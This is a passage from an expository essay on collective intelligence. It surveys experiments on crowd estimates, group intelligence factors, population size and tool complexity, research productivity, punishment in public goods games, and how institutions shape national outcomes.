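These figures depend on the voters being independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose 51 of the 101 voters take their opinion from the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time. Those 51 voters are a majority, so the group is right 60% of the time instead of 98%. Voters can also lose their independence without knowing one another's opinions, for example if they have all seen the same misleading photograph.

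### Seeing other people's guesses

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people learn what others think. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of 12 sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006 (there were 198). They gave five estimates for each question. Between estimates, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for two others, and nothing for the remaining two. They earned money only for accuracy.

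When students saw one another's guesses, the guesses moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The true answer, which had been near the middle of the guesses, ended up closer to the edge. The students also grew more confident in their guesses.

Suppose the three people with the jar talk and change their guesses to 102, 105 and 108. Their average is still 105. A stranger who saw the new guesses might wrongly conclude that the jar holds between 102 and 108 coins. But each of the three is now closer to the truth, and their average squared error has fallen from 375 to 31. By the identity, this error always falls when diversity shrinks and the crowd's error stays the same. Influence can therefore help the people guessing while misleading an outsider who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

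In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in which the groups' averages improved too. As Becker (2018) explains in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, they recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the calories in a plate of food or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Most participants joined networks of 40. They guessed once alone and then twice more, each time after seeing their neighbours' average guess. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, and in the other half one person had far more than anyone else. The other 320 participants revised their guesses without seeing anybody else's.

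In the equal networks, the average person's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People who revised alone improved by only 3%, and their groups' averages did not improve. In the networks with a central person, the error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the other way.

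Becker explains the improvement with a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people mix their own view with their neighbours':

new guess = α × own guess + (1 − α) × neighbours' average

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 70 and 95, an average of 75. If each person moves halfway to the average of the other two, the guesses become 71.25, 73.75 and 80, and their average is still 75. But if the person who guessed 95 keeps that guess while the others revise theirs, the average rises to 80. In the experiment, people who started closer to the truth revised less, and groups where this tendency was stronger improved more. This tendency wouldn't have helped the first three people with the jar, whose average was already better than their best guess.

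The two experiments disagree partly because the Zurich study was small. Becker's simulations suggest that it had too few groups to detect a modest improvement. The combined estimates in Zurich did improve slightly, but Lorenz and colleagues suspected a coincidence. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed such enormous numbers that the average was far too high. For the population density of Switzerland, for example, the average guess was 2,644 people per square kilometre, and the true figure was 184. Seeing the high average led most students to revise their guesses in the right direction.

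The distribution of first guesses matters more generally. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including both of these. Equal influence worked better when the first guesses followed a bell curve, and unequal influence worked better when they had a long upper tail, as most did. To see why, suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 80 and one guesses 2,000. The average is 272. Giving one randomly chosen person an extra third of the total weight has a nine in ten chance of lowering the average to 208, because nine of the ten people guessed 80, and a one in ten chance of raising it to 848.

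This is an argument for unequal influence only if being closer most of the time matters more than avoiding an occasional huge error. By expected squared error, the plain average of 272 is much safer. The middle guess, 80, would be better than either. Still, the reanalysis makes it hard to defend a general rule that people should stay apart or that they should talk.

### A general ability of groups

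Groups in these experiments only had to produce a number, but most groups outside the laboratory do many kinds of work. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, real groups outperformed the best of the people working alone on only 5 of 20 tasks, so success might depend entirely on the task. But psychologists have known since 1904 that a person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and they explain much of this pattern by a single factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups.

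"Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" (2010) reports two studies of 699 people in total. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18%. The groups then played checkers against a computer. A group's score on the first factor correlated with its checkers result at 0.52, whereas the average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, found a factor of about the same size.

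A modest correlation between the tasks is enough to produce the 43%. If five tasks all correlate at 0.28, the average in the first study, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or about 42%. It would account for 20% even if the tasks were unrelated. Based on its squared correlations with the separate tasks, the factor accounts for 74% of the differences between groups on the visual puzzles but only 14% on brainstorming.

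Groups tended to score higher when their members did better, on average, on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with a larger proportion of women also tended to score higher, mainly because women did better on the eyes test. Groups tended to score lower when a few people dominated the conversation. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the score.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. The factor explained little of the variation on many tasks, and they suspected that some groups hadn't tried. Groups that make no effort score badly on everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. According to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), at least one team scored zero when given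 ten minutes to list uses for a brick. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data didn't support the suspicion about effort. If the suspicion were correct, an employer might still want to know which teams do badly at everything, but the other teams' higher scores wouldn't be good evidence that they were intelligent.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta raised a different objection in 2017, that a group's intelligence comes mostly from the intelligence of its members. In three studies with 312 people, they too found a general factor, but the members' own IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups on that factor. They found no support for the effects of turn-taking or the number of women.

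These results are hard to decide between because the studies are small and most of the successful ones come from one circle of researchers. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that every attempt by Woolley's collaborators to reproduce the group factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The group factor correlated with performance on a further task at an average of 0.26 across eight samples, compared with only 0.06 for members' average IQ across five samples. However, three older reviews of a much larger literature put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28, so members' ability may predict performance about as well as the group factor does.

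The largest analysis supporting the factor is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. But all 22 studies were the team's own, and *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that the analysis left out independent studies, most of which had reached other conclusions.

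Rowe and colleagues also tested 85 students at an Australian university, in 29 groups. Two factors fitted the results better than one, and resembled the usual division of individual intelligence into acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. None of Woolley's three predictors worked. But with so few groups, the study could reliably detect only a strong relationship like the one with checkers, so it is weak evidence against smaller effects.

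The factor's supporters have since revised their account of it. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, went back to the 22 studies and found that a model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, explained the data better than the alternatives they tried. Groups do seem to differ in how well they handle a range of well-defined tasks, but it is still unsettled whether these differences reflect anything more than their members' ability and effort. The advice to recruit people who score well on the eyes test has weaker support. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that most healthy people score near the top of that test, so it is poor at telling them apart.

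### Does diversity beat ability?

If Bates and Gupta are right, an employer should build a team by hiring the most capable people available. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a varied team could do better than a team of the best individuals. Their main evidence was a simulation in which searchers move around a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every searcher has three step sizes between 1 and 12, such as 2, 7 and 11. It tries them in order, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does.

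Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible searchers (12 × 11 × 10) by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Each member took over where the last had got stuck. The random team reached an average value of about 94.5, and the team of the ten best reached about 92.6. The best searchers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

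Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which a small example illustrates. A problem has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ann can get from 1 or 2 to 4, but can't improve on 3. Bob can improve only on 3, which he turns into 4. From a random starting point, Ann averages 3.75 and Bob averages 2.75. Ten copies of Ann still average 3.75, because they all get stuck at 3. Ann and Bob together always reach 4.

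The theorem assumes that no searcher can solve the problem from every starting point, that some searcher can always improve on an imperfect solution, and that one type of searcher is better than the others. Its pool of searchers is so large that the "best" team consists entirely of copies of the best searcher. A large enough random team will include every type, so it always finds the best solution.

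In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that this makes the theorem trivial. Because the best team contains only copies of one searcher, it can do no better than that searcher alone, while the assumptions guarantee that a team with every type will succeed. Real teams aren't made up of identical members. Her criticism of the theorem is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the simulation, where the ten best searchers all differ. She argued that random teams succeeded in the simulation because of randomness, not diversity, but the philosopher Daniel Singer disputed this in 2019.

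The simulation's random landscape is a more serious problem. When neighbouring points have unrelated values, experience with one stretch of the circle doesn't help on the next, so searchers can develop hardly any expertise. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found in 2019 that teams of the best searchers could win once the landscape was smoother. Bridge-building is more like the smooth landscape, because a design that works for one bridge will probably work for a similar one. Hong and Page's work is a good reason to prefer a colleague with a different approach over a second person who thinks exactly like the first, but not to replace the engineers with people picked at random.

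The searchers also agree completely on what each solution is worth, and none ever makes a solution worse. People on a team may not recognize that a member's change is an improvement, or may disagree about whether it is one.

### From the laboratory to a society

A society contains many small groups, such as juries, cabinets and research teams, and experiments give fairly direct evidence about them. Experiments can also isolate causes in a way that history can't. Becker and his colleagues assigned people to networks at random, so the difference between their groups came from who could see whose guesses, not from who the people were.

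Treating a whole society as a larger version of such a group is much riskier. Five people can all take a turn in an hour's conversation, but in a society of fifty million, rules and media have to determine who gets heard. There is also little support for a single score of a society's intelligence. Rowe and colleagues describe a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, which found one general factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. Tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflicting motives, as governing a country does, needed several factors.

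The experimenters also tried to give everyone the same goal. In Zurich, nobody could earn more by misleading the others, but a few students still entered absurdly high numbers for fun, some to see how far they could push the group's average. Lorenz and colleagues removed those answers from the data. Nobody filters out such answers in a society, where some people have much stronger reasons to distort what others believe.

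Laboratory groups also don't have to notice the problem or act on the answer, which are two of the hardest parts of solving a problem. The students in Zurich received their questions from the experimenters and learned the right answers a few minutes later. James Lancaster's voyage gave good evidence that lemon juice prevented scurvy, but the British Navy took nearly two centuries to adopt the remedy.

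## Do larger and better connected societies achieve more?

On the collective-brain view, a large society in close touch with its neighbours should have more and better tools than a small, isolated one, and a society that loses contact with others should lose skills. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to islands, so they have looked for natural experiments in history.

### Tasmania

Henrich built his 2004 model to explain how the Tasmanians lost skills after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits known to anthropologists.

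Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that the Tasmanians lost much. The only artefacts they are known to have given up are bone points, probably about 4,000 years ago. Bone points are easy to make. Someone breaks a long bone and rubs the broken end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building seaworthy bark canoes and mining ochre, which are all harder. In Henrich's model, a shrinking pool of learners loses the hardest skills first, so the Tasmanians should have lost their canoes before their bone points.

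However, a simple tool may be one part of a difficult craft. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, their reply to Vaesen and colleagues, point out that people who forget how to make bowstrings lose working bows, and their skill at making arrows becomes useless too. If the Tasmanians used bone points to make fitted clothing, they may have lost that whole craft along with the points. Derex and Mesoudi list warm clothing among the apparent losses in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*. But clothing rarely survives in the ground, and Henrich and colleagues left the detailed Tasmanian evidence for another paper, adding that the theory depends little on any one example. Even if that is true, Tasmania remains a weak illustration of the theory. Derex was still citing it in 2026 as a well-known case of lost complex tools.

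In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that rising seas had separated: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out long before. The match between size and technology is striking, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

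### Fishing tools in Oceania

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools that ten Pacific island societies in similar surroundings used around the time of early European contact.

| Society | Population | Kinds of fishing tool | Contact with other islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | 13 | Low |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | 22 | Low |
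| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | 24 | Low |
| Yap | 4,791 | 43 | High |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | 33 | High |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | 19 | High |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | 40 | High |
| Manus | 13,000 | 28 | Low |
| Tonga | 17,500 | 55 | High |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | 71 | Low |

Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and between five and six times as many kinds of tool. Across all ten societies, one with twice the population of another tended to have about a fifth more kinds of tool, based on a line fitted to the logarithms of population and tool count. The pattern holds without Hawaii. Contact seems to have helped too, since better-connected Yap had far more kinds of tool than Santa Cruz, but the well-connected Trobriand Islands had fewer than remote Tikopia.

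Ten societies is still a small sample, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, an analysis of data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania, concludes that the Oceanic figures don't support Henrich's model. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found the same relationship in 40 groups of small-scale food producers. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of tool parts. The risk of running out of food did not explain the pattern.

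Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no relationship between population size and how elaborate people's tools were. Several found that people had more elaborate tools where food was less reliable. A family that will starve if the seal hunt fails has a good reason to make a specialised harpoon, even if it has few neighbours.

### The dispute between Vaesen and Henrich

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two supported the theory and six did not. One of the two was by Mark Collard, one of Vaesen's co-authors.

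Henrich and colleagues replied that most of the negative studies had measured the wrong population. Their theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, which may be far larger than the number living in one group. The hunter-gatherers of western North America traded widely, and many of them used shells as money. The negative studies treated nine Shoshone groups as separate cases, though these groups intermarried and held rituals together. Henrich and colleagues compared this to counting the tools in different American cities and expecting the larger cities to have more.

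Even the population figures were doubtful. The source behind most of the negative results puts the North Foothills Yokuts at 360 people, but two other sources give 3,900. Errors of that size could hide a real relationship. Henrich and colleagues also pointed out that several of the six studies used much the same data and that one contained no statistical test.

These are good reasons not to count each of the six studies as a refutation of the theory, but the studies still don't support it. If unmeasured contact can explain away any negative result, the theory becomes very hard to test. Henrich and colleagues also cited evidence that languages with more speakers have more sounds and gain words faster. Derex and Mesoudi, who both signed the reply, later described the evidence on language as mixed.

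The other half of the dispute was about Henrich's model, which assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues objected that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that population size has no effect on skill if they learn only from them. Henrich and colleagues answered that his original paper had covered this case. If only a fraction of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, skill changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. For example, if one learner in ten copies the best person, a population that would improve if everyone did so still improves, but at a tenth of the speed.

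Field studies suggest that people often learn both from their parents and from others. Boys among the Aka of central Africa say they learned most skills from their fathers, but they also learn from great elephant hunters. The objection that everyone learns only from parents is therefore weak.

Vaesen and colleagues raised two other, stronger objections. First, people can respond to the loss of experts by practising more, which the model leaves out. Second, larger societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than a farmer who occasionally makes a nail, so a large society could have better tools even if nobody surpassed the person they copied. Henrich and colleagues agree that specialisation matters and see it as a product of accumulating knowledge. That is plausible, but then a correlation between population and tools can't show which process produced it.

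Real learners can't search an entire population for the best person to copy. *Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution* modelled people with realistically small networks and found that the number of people each learner knew and the accuracy of copying usually mattered more than the total population. A country of ten million villagers who each know only their neighbours might therefore have little advantage over a country of one million.

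### Arrowheads and fishing nets

Experiments avoid the problem of deciding who belongs to a population. Maxime Derex and his colleagues published the best-known one in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them a video of how to draw either an arrowhead or a fishing net on a computer. The net was harder to draw but caught more food. The students played 15 rounds, seeing their teammates' designs and scores after each. Most began with worse tools than the one in the video. By the end, groups of 8 and 16 had matched or surpassed it, and the two sizes performed about equally well.

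Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse than smaller ones. Their method assumed that people in a group behave independently. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that someone playing alone would have an 80% chance of ending up with the simple arrowhead. If each person independently has a 20% chance of still making nets, the chance that at least one member of a group does is

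1 − 0.8^n

This comes to 36% for two people, 59% for four, 83% for eight and 97% for sixteen. A large group is therefore much more likely to keep the skill, even if its members are no better at it. Students in larger groups made nets slightly more often, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Derex accepted that much of the effect might come from having more people, and argued that the theory predicted this.

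This helps only if other people can later learn from the person who kept the skill. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, showed how this learning can fail. They had 543 students build paper planes. Some students worked alone, while the others formed chains of eight generations in which each person studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation. When people studied one plane, the planes flew 1.21 metres further by the eighth generation. When they studied two or four, the planes did not improve, although better planes were available to copy. The more planes people had to study, the less accurately they copied any of them.

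Derex and Mesoudi object that the students couldn't choose which plane to study, whereas the learners in Henrich's model can. They count five experiments, from four research groups, in which larger groups did better. These results are compatible with the plane experiment, because having more people to learn from helps when learners can tell who is worth copying and may hurt when they have to give everyone equal attention.

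### When separation helps

Seeing who is doing best can also be a disadvantage. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six to develop a remedy for a virus by mixing three ingredients at a time, with 72 attempts per player. In fully connected groups, each player saw what the other five had made after every attempt. Partly connected groups were divided into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies. From the 36th attempt, one player occasionally moved to another pair.

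Two routes led to a better remedy. Certain mixtures produced a new ingredient, A1, which could lead to A2 and then A3. Others led to B1, B2 and B3. The best remedies combined A3 and B3, so a group had to explore both routes to make them.

None of the fully connected groups found both ingredients, but 58% of the partly connected groups did. The fully connected groups did better at first. When one player made a discovery, the others usually adopted it within two attempts, and soon all six were on the same route. On average they produced their best remedy after 35 attempts. By then, switching to the other route would have meant accepting a much lower score for a while.

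The separate pairs had a better chance of taking different routes. If each pair were equally likely to take either route, all three would take the same one a quarter of the time. This happened in three of the 12 partly connected groups, which then had nothing to combine. When pairs on different routes met, a visitor could bring the missing ingredient.

The task suited partly connected groups because it rewarded combination and let players copy a remedy perfectly after seeing it once. Three pairs of real potters, by contrast, might each forget how to fire a glaze before they met. Better connected groups did better in an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, where players searched a map and could jump to any point on it. Derex and Mesoudi report that in models with both forgetting and combination, groups do best at intermediate levels of contact. They suggest that skills that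 are hard to learn may need dense networks, while an idea of obvious value can spread through occasional visits.

### Cities

Henrich and colleagues also cite modern cities, where a larger population goes with more patents. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues measured this in 2007. They fitted data on cities to the equation

Y = Y₀N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is the total of something in it, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, a city with twice the population has twice as much. If β is greater than 1, it has more than twice as much. The last column gives what the exponents for American cities imply for each resident.

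| Measure | Exponent β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | +21% |
| Total wages | 1.12 | +9% |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 | +12% |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | −15% |

Large cities therefore seem to produce more invention and need less infrastructure per person. Bettencourt and colleagues attributed the gains to more contact between people. Crime per person also rises, so contact may help people do harm as readily as it helps them invent.

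The exponents depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. The City of London, London's financial district, has fewer than 10,000 residents but more than half a million workers. Its output per resident looks enormous if the boundary excludes the commuters' homes, and much more ordinary if it includes them. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues used population density and commuting to draw thousands of alternative boundaries for the cities of England and Wales. Most of the measures they examined rose roughly in proportion to population. For the others, the exponent changed considerably with the boundary.

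The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised another problem in 2011. Large cities have more of almost everything, so a graph of total output against population will look regular even if population is a poor predictor of output per person. When he looked at output per person instead, he found that size predicted relatively little of the difference between American cities, and he couldn't tell from the data whether the relationship followed the power law or another curve, such as a logarithm.

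Ambitious people also move to big cities. In 2019 Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues used Swedish population records to separate this effect from the effect of living in a city, and attributed only about half of the rise in wages per person with city size to social interaction. If the same were true of the American exponent for wages, the interaction from doubling a city's population would raise wages per person by about 4% instead of 9%. The distinction matters for a whole society because when an engineer moves from a small town to a capital, the town loses the talent that the capital gains, so the country gains only if she does better work there.

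### More researchers, slower progress

If more people produce more ideas, the enormous growth of research should have sped up progress. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". They defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

For the whole American economy, research productivity is the growth rate of total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital don't explain) divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Growth was therefore only a little over half as fast (23/41 = 0.56).

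The pattern was similar for particular technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Each researcher may still have achieved as much as before, or more, in some senses. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and billions by 2014. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that total factor productivity grows by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. If so, its percentage growth rate was bound to fall. But if 23 times as many researchers produce the same yearly amount, each still contributes one twenty-third as much.

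One explanation is that researchers made the easier discoveries first. Another, which the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge, is that people have more to learn before they can add anything new. The knowledge a collective brain accumulates would then slow its further progress, because young scientists spend longer catching up and each knows a smaller part of the whole.

The more recent "Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas" (2025), by Teresa Fort and colleagues, linked American firms to their patents over 46 years. It found that researchers were producing more patents each and that the relationship between patents and a firm's growth was fairly stable, but that growth unrelated to patenting had weakened. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms also file them to keep rivals away. Still, the result is a reason not to blame the whole slowdown on research,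 since firms may also have become worse at growing in other ways.

### Kasparov versus the World

Researchers can work on separate problems, but a chess team has to agree on each move. In Kasparov's 1999 game against the World, more than 50,000 people took part and had a day to vote on each move. Four young players, including 15-year-old Irina Krush, suggested moves, and volunteers analysed the position in an online forum. Kasparov won a close game after four months and 62 moves, and said it was the hardest he had ever worked on a game.

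In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used the team's game against Kasparov as evidence that human brains don't combine well. He later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum and could follow their thinking, while they could not follow his. Yudkowsky accepted that this substantially weakened the evidence.

The game still illustrates why adding people helps less with some tasks than others. One bad move can undo fifty good ones, and a team that avoids serious mistakes on 99% of its moves has only a 55% chance of getting through 60 moves without one (0.99^60). Adding voters doesn't help if most of them can't recognise the best analysis, or if it reaches them late, as Krush's did at a critical point near the end. But the team probably played far better than most of its members could have alone, so it may have gained a great deal from working together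 without matching Kasparov.

In 2025 more than 143,000 people together held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The draw does not show that larger crowds play better, because these are single games under different rules, and by 2025 anyone tempted to cheat had a chess program stronger than Carlsen on their phone.

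### How much size helps

The benefit of size depends on the task. When one person's success is enough, as in keeping a skill alive, extra people help less and less as the group grows. Going from two students to four raised the chance that somebody still made nets by 23 percentage points, but going from eight to sixteen raised it by only 14. When people can combine discoveries, the gains may continue for longer, if the groups haven't all made the same ones. When everyone must agree on each step, the ability to recognise a good answer can matter more than the number of people looking for one.

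The figures for islands, cities and research also measure different things. In Oceania, a society with twice the population had about a fifth more kinds of fishing tool, a stock built up over centuries. Patents in American cities are a yearly flow, and they rose faster than population. Research productivity concerns the growth rate of the stock of ideas, which can fall even while the flow of new ideas increases. None of these figures measures the effect of doubling humanity, because the societies compared could also learn from one another.

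A society's size can't compensate indefinitely if each advance makes the next one harder. Research productivity halves every 13 years, so a country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. If 1% of a constant workforce does research today, the whole workforce would have to do it in about 86 years. This is one reason economists have modelled what would happen if machines did the research.

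## How much do institutions change what the same people achieve?

A country can't keep doubling its research effort every 13 years, but it can change its rules. The ideal test of how much that helps would be to watch the same people live under two sets of rules. Experimenters can arrange this for a couple of hours. The only evidence over decades comes from history, where rules rarely change without something else changing too.

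### Letting players punish free-riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play the public goods game, again in groups of four with 20 tokens each. The students played ten rounds by the ordinary rules and ten in which they could see what each of the others had given and pay to punish them. One punishment point cost one token and removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and removed all of them. Some students played the rounds with punishment first and others played them last, so practice alone can't explain the difference between the two sets of rounds.

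| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. In one group, all four players gave nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it. Purely selfish players would never have paid to punish strangers they were unlikely to meet again. Fehr and Gächter think the actual players did so out of anger.

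Earnings rose much less than contributions. In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. The permanent groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more in the last round. Their higher contributions alone would have raised earnings in that round by 41%, from 21.9 tokens to 30.9, but punishing and being punished cost them about half of that gain.

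### Letting players talk

Everyone in the public goods game can see that the best contribution is 20, but the users of a fishery first have to work out how much fishing is too much. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people sharing such a resource could govern themselves if they could talk, fine one another, or do both.

Eight players each divided 25 tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 per token, and the shared resource. If the group put X tokens into the resource, its gain over the safe investment was

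gain = 18X − X²/4

The gain peaks at 324, when X is 36. At that point, one more token earns its owner 7.6 but reduces the other players' earnings by 7.9. Selfish players would therefore continue to 64 tokens, where the gain is 128, or 39% of the maximum.

Real groups did even worse, reaching about 21%. Groups that could talk between rounds reached about 73%, although nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that could impose fines but not talk reached 37%, but only 9% after subtracting the fines and the fees players paid to impose them. Groups that talked and chose to adopt their own system of fines reached 93%, or 90% after those costs. Only a handful of groups played under each rule, so the exact percentages could easily have been different.

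The later experiment in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* also used a resource whose returns were not simply proportional to use. Talk helped, but punishment did not, whether or not the players could talk. A likely reason is that players cannot easily use fines to tell each other what a fair share is. Fehr and Gächter may have found a large effect of punishment partly because players in their game did not need to be told this.

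### The same game in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The students were of similar age and mostly middle class. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and group members stayed the same throughout. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target.

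| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no detectable difference in the other five. Students in Melbourne gave less than those anywhere else until they could punish one another, so one can't simply divide the cities into cooperative and uncooperative ones.

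The cities differed most in whom the students punished. Students in nearly every city punished free-riders to a similar degree, but in some cities they were just as hard on people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens. Revenge seems to be part of the explanation, since people who had just been punished were more likely to punish high contributors in the next round. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects.

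An example shows why this ruins the rule. Suppose a player expects six punishment points for keeping everything and none for giving everything. At 3 tokens per point, the punishment would cost the player 18 tokens, more than the 12 saved by keeping, so even a selfish player gives. If the player also expects three points for giving everything, giving avoids only 9 tokens of punishment, and a selfish player keeps the money.

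Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. A sample of only 16 cities is too small to show whether weak courts lead people to take revenge or whether both have another cause. The economist Herbert Gintis linked the pattern to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China doesn't fit, since students there seldom punished high contributors.

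### Korea since partition

Korea was a single country for centuries and then a Japanese colony. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided it along the 38th parallel, which matched no earlier border. The North adopted central planning and collective farms, while the South kept private firms and private land. The North began with most of the heavy industry and electric power, and it may have stayed level with the South until around 1970. The Bank of Korea estimates that by 2023 income per person was about thirty times higher in the South. If the two were level when the Korean War ended in 1953, income per person in the South must have grown about 5% a year faster for 70 years.

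Ancestry, language and climate can't plausibly explain a gap that large between people who shared them. The populations weren't quite identical, because many landowners, merchants and Christians fled south, but their departure is unlikely to have made a country thirty times poorer. Germany provides similar evidence, since workers in the East were producing far less than those in the West when the country reunited in 1990.

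It is much harder to tell which rules made the difference. South Korea became a democracy only in 1987, after decades of rapid growth under authoritarian governments that steered credit towards favoured exporters. North and South Korea also had different allies and trading partners, and the North lost Soviet support around 1990. On the collective-brain view, isolation matters too. North Korea has about 26 million people, far more than Tasmania ever had, but its government lets few of them learn from foreigners. Since that restriction is itself part of the North's institutions, the comparison can't separate the effect of institutions from the effect of contact with outsiders.

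### The settler-mortality study

Comparing more countries raises a different problem, which is that rich countries may have good courts simply because they can afford them. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, tried to get around this in 2001. Frankel (2024), in *The Economics Nobel Prize and Settler Mortality*, uses one word, "institutions", to sum up their explanation of why some countries grew rich.

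"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" requires an instrument, meaning something that pushed countries towards better or worse institutions but affected today's incomes in no other way. It uses the death rate that European settlers could have expected from disease. Where Europeans could survive, many settled and set up protections for private property. Where many died, colonial governments mostly extracted wealth. These institutions tended to outlast the empires.

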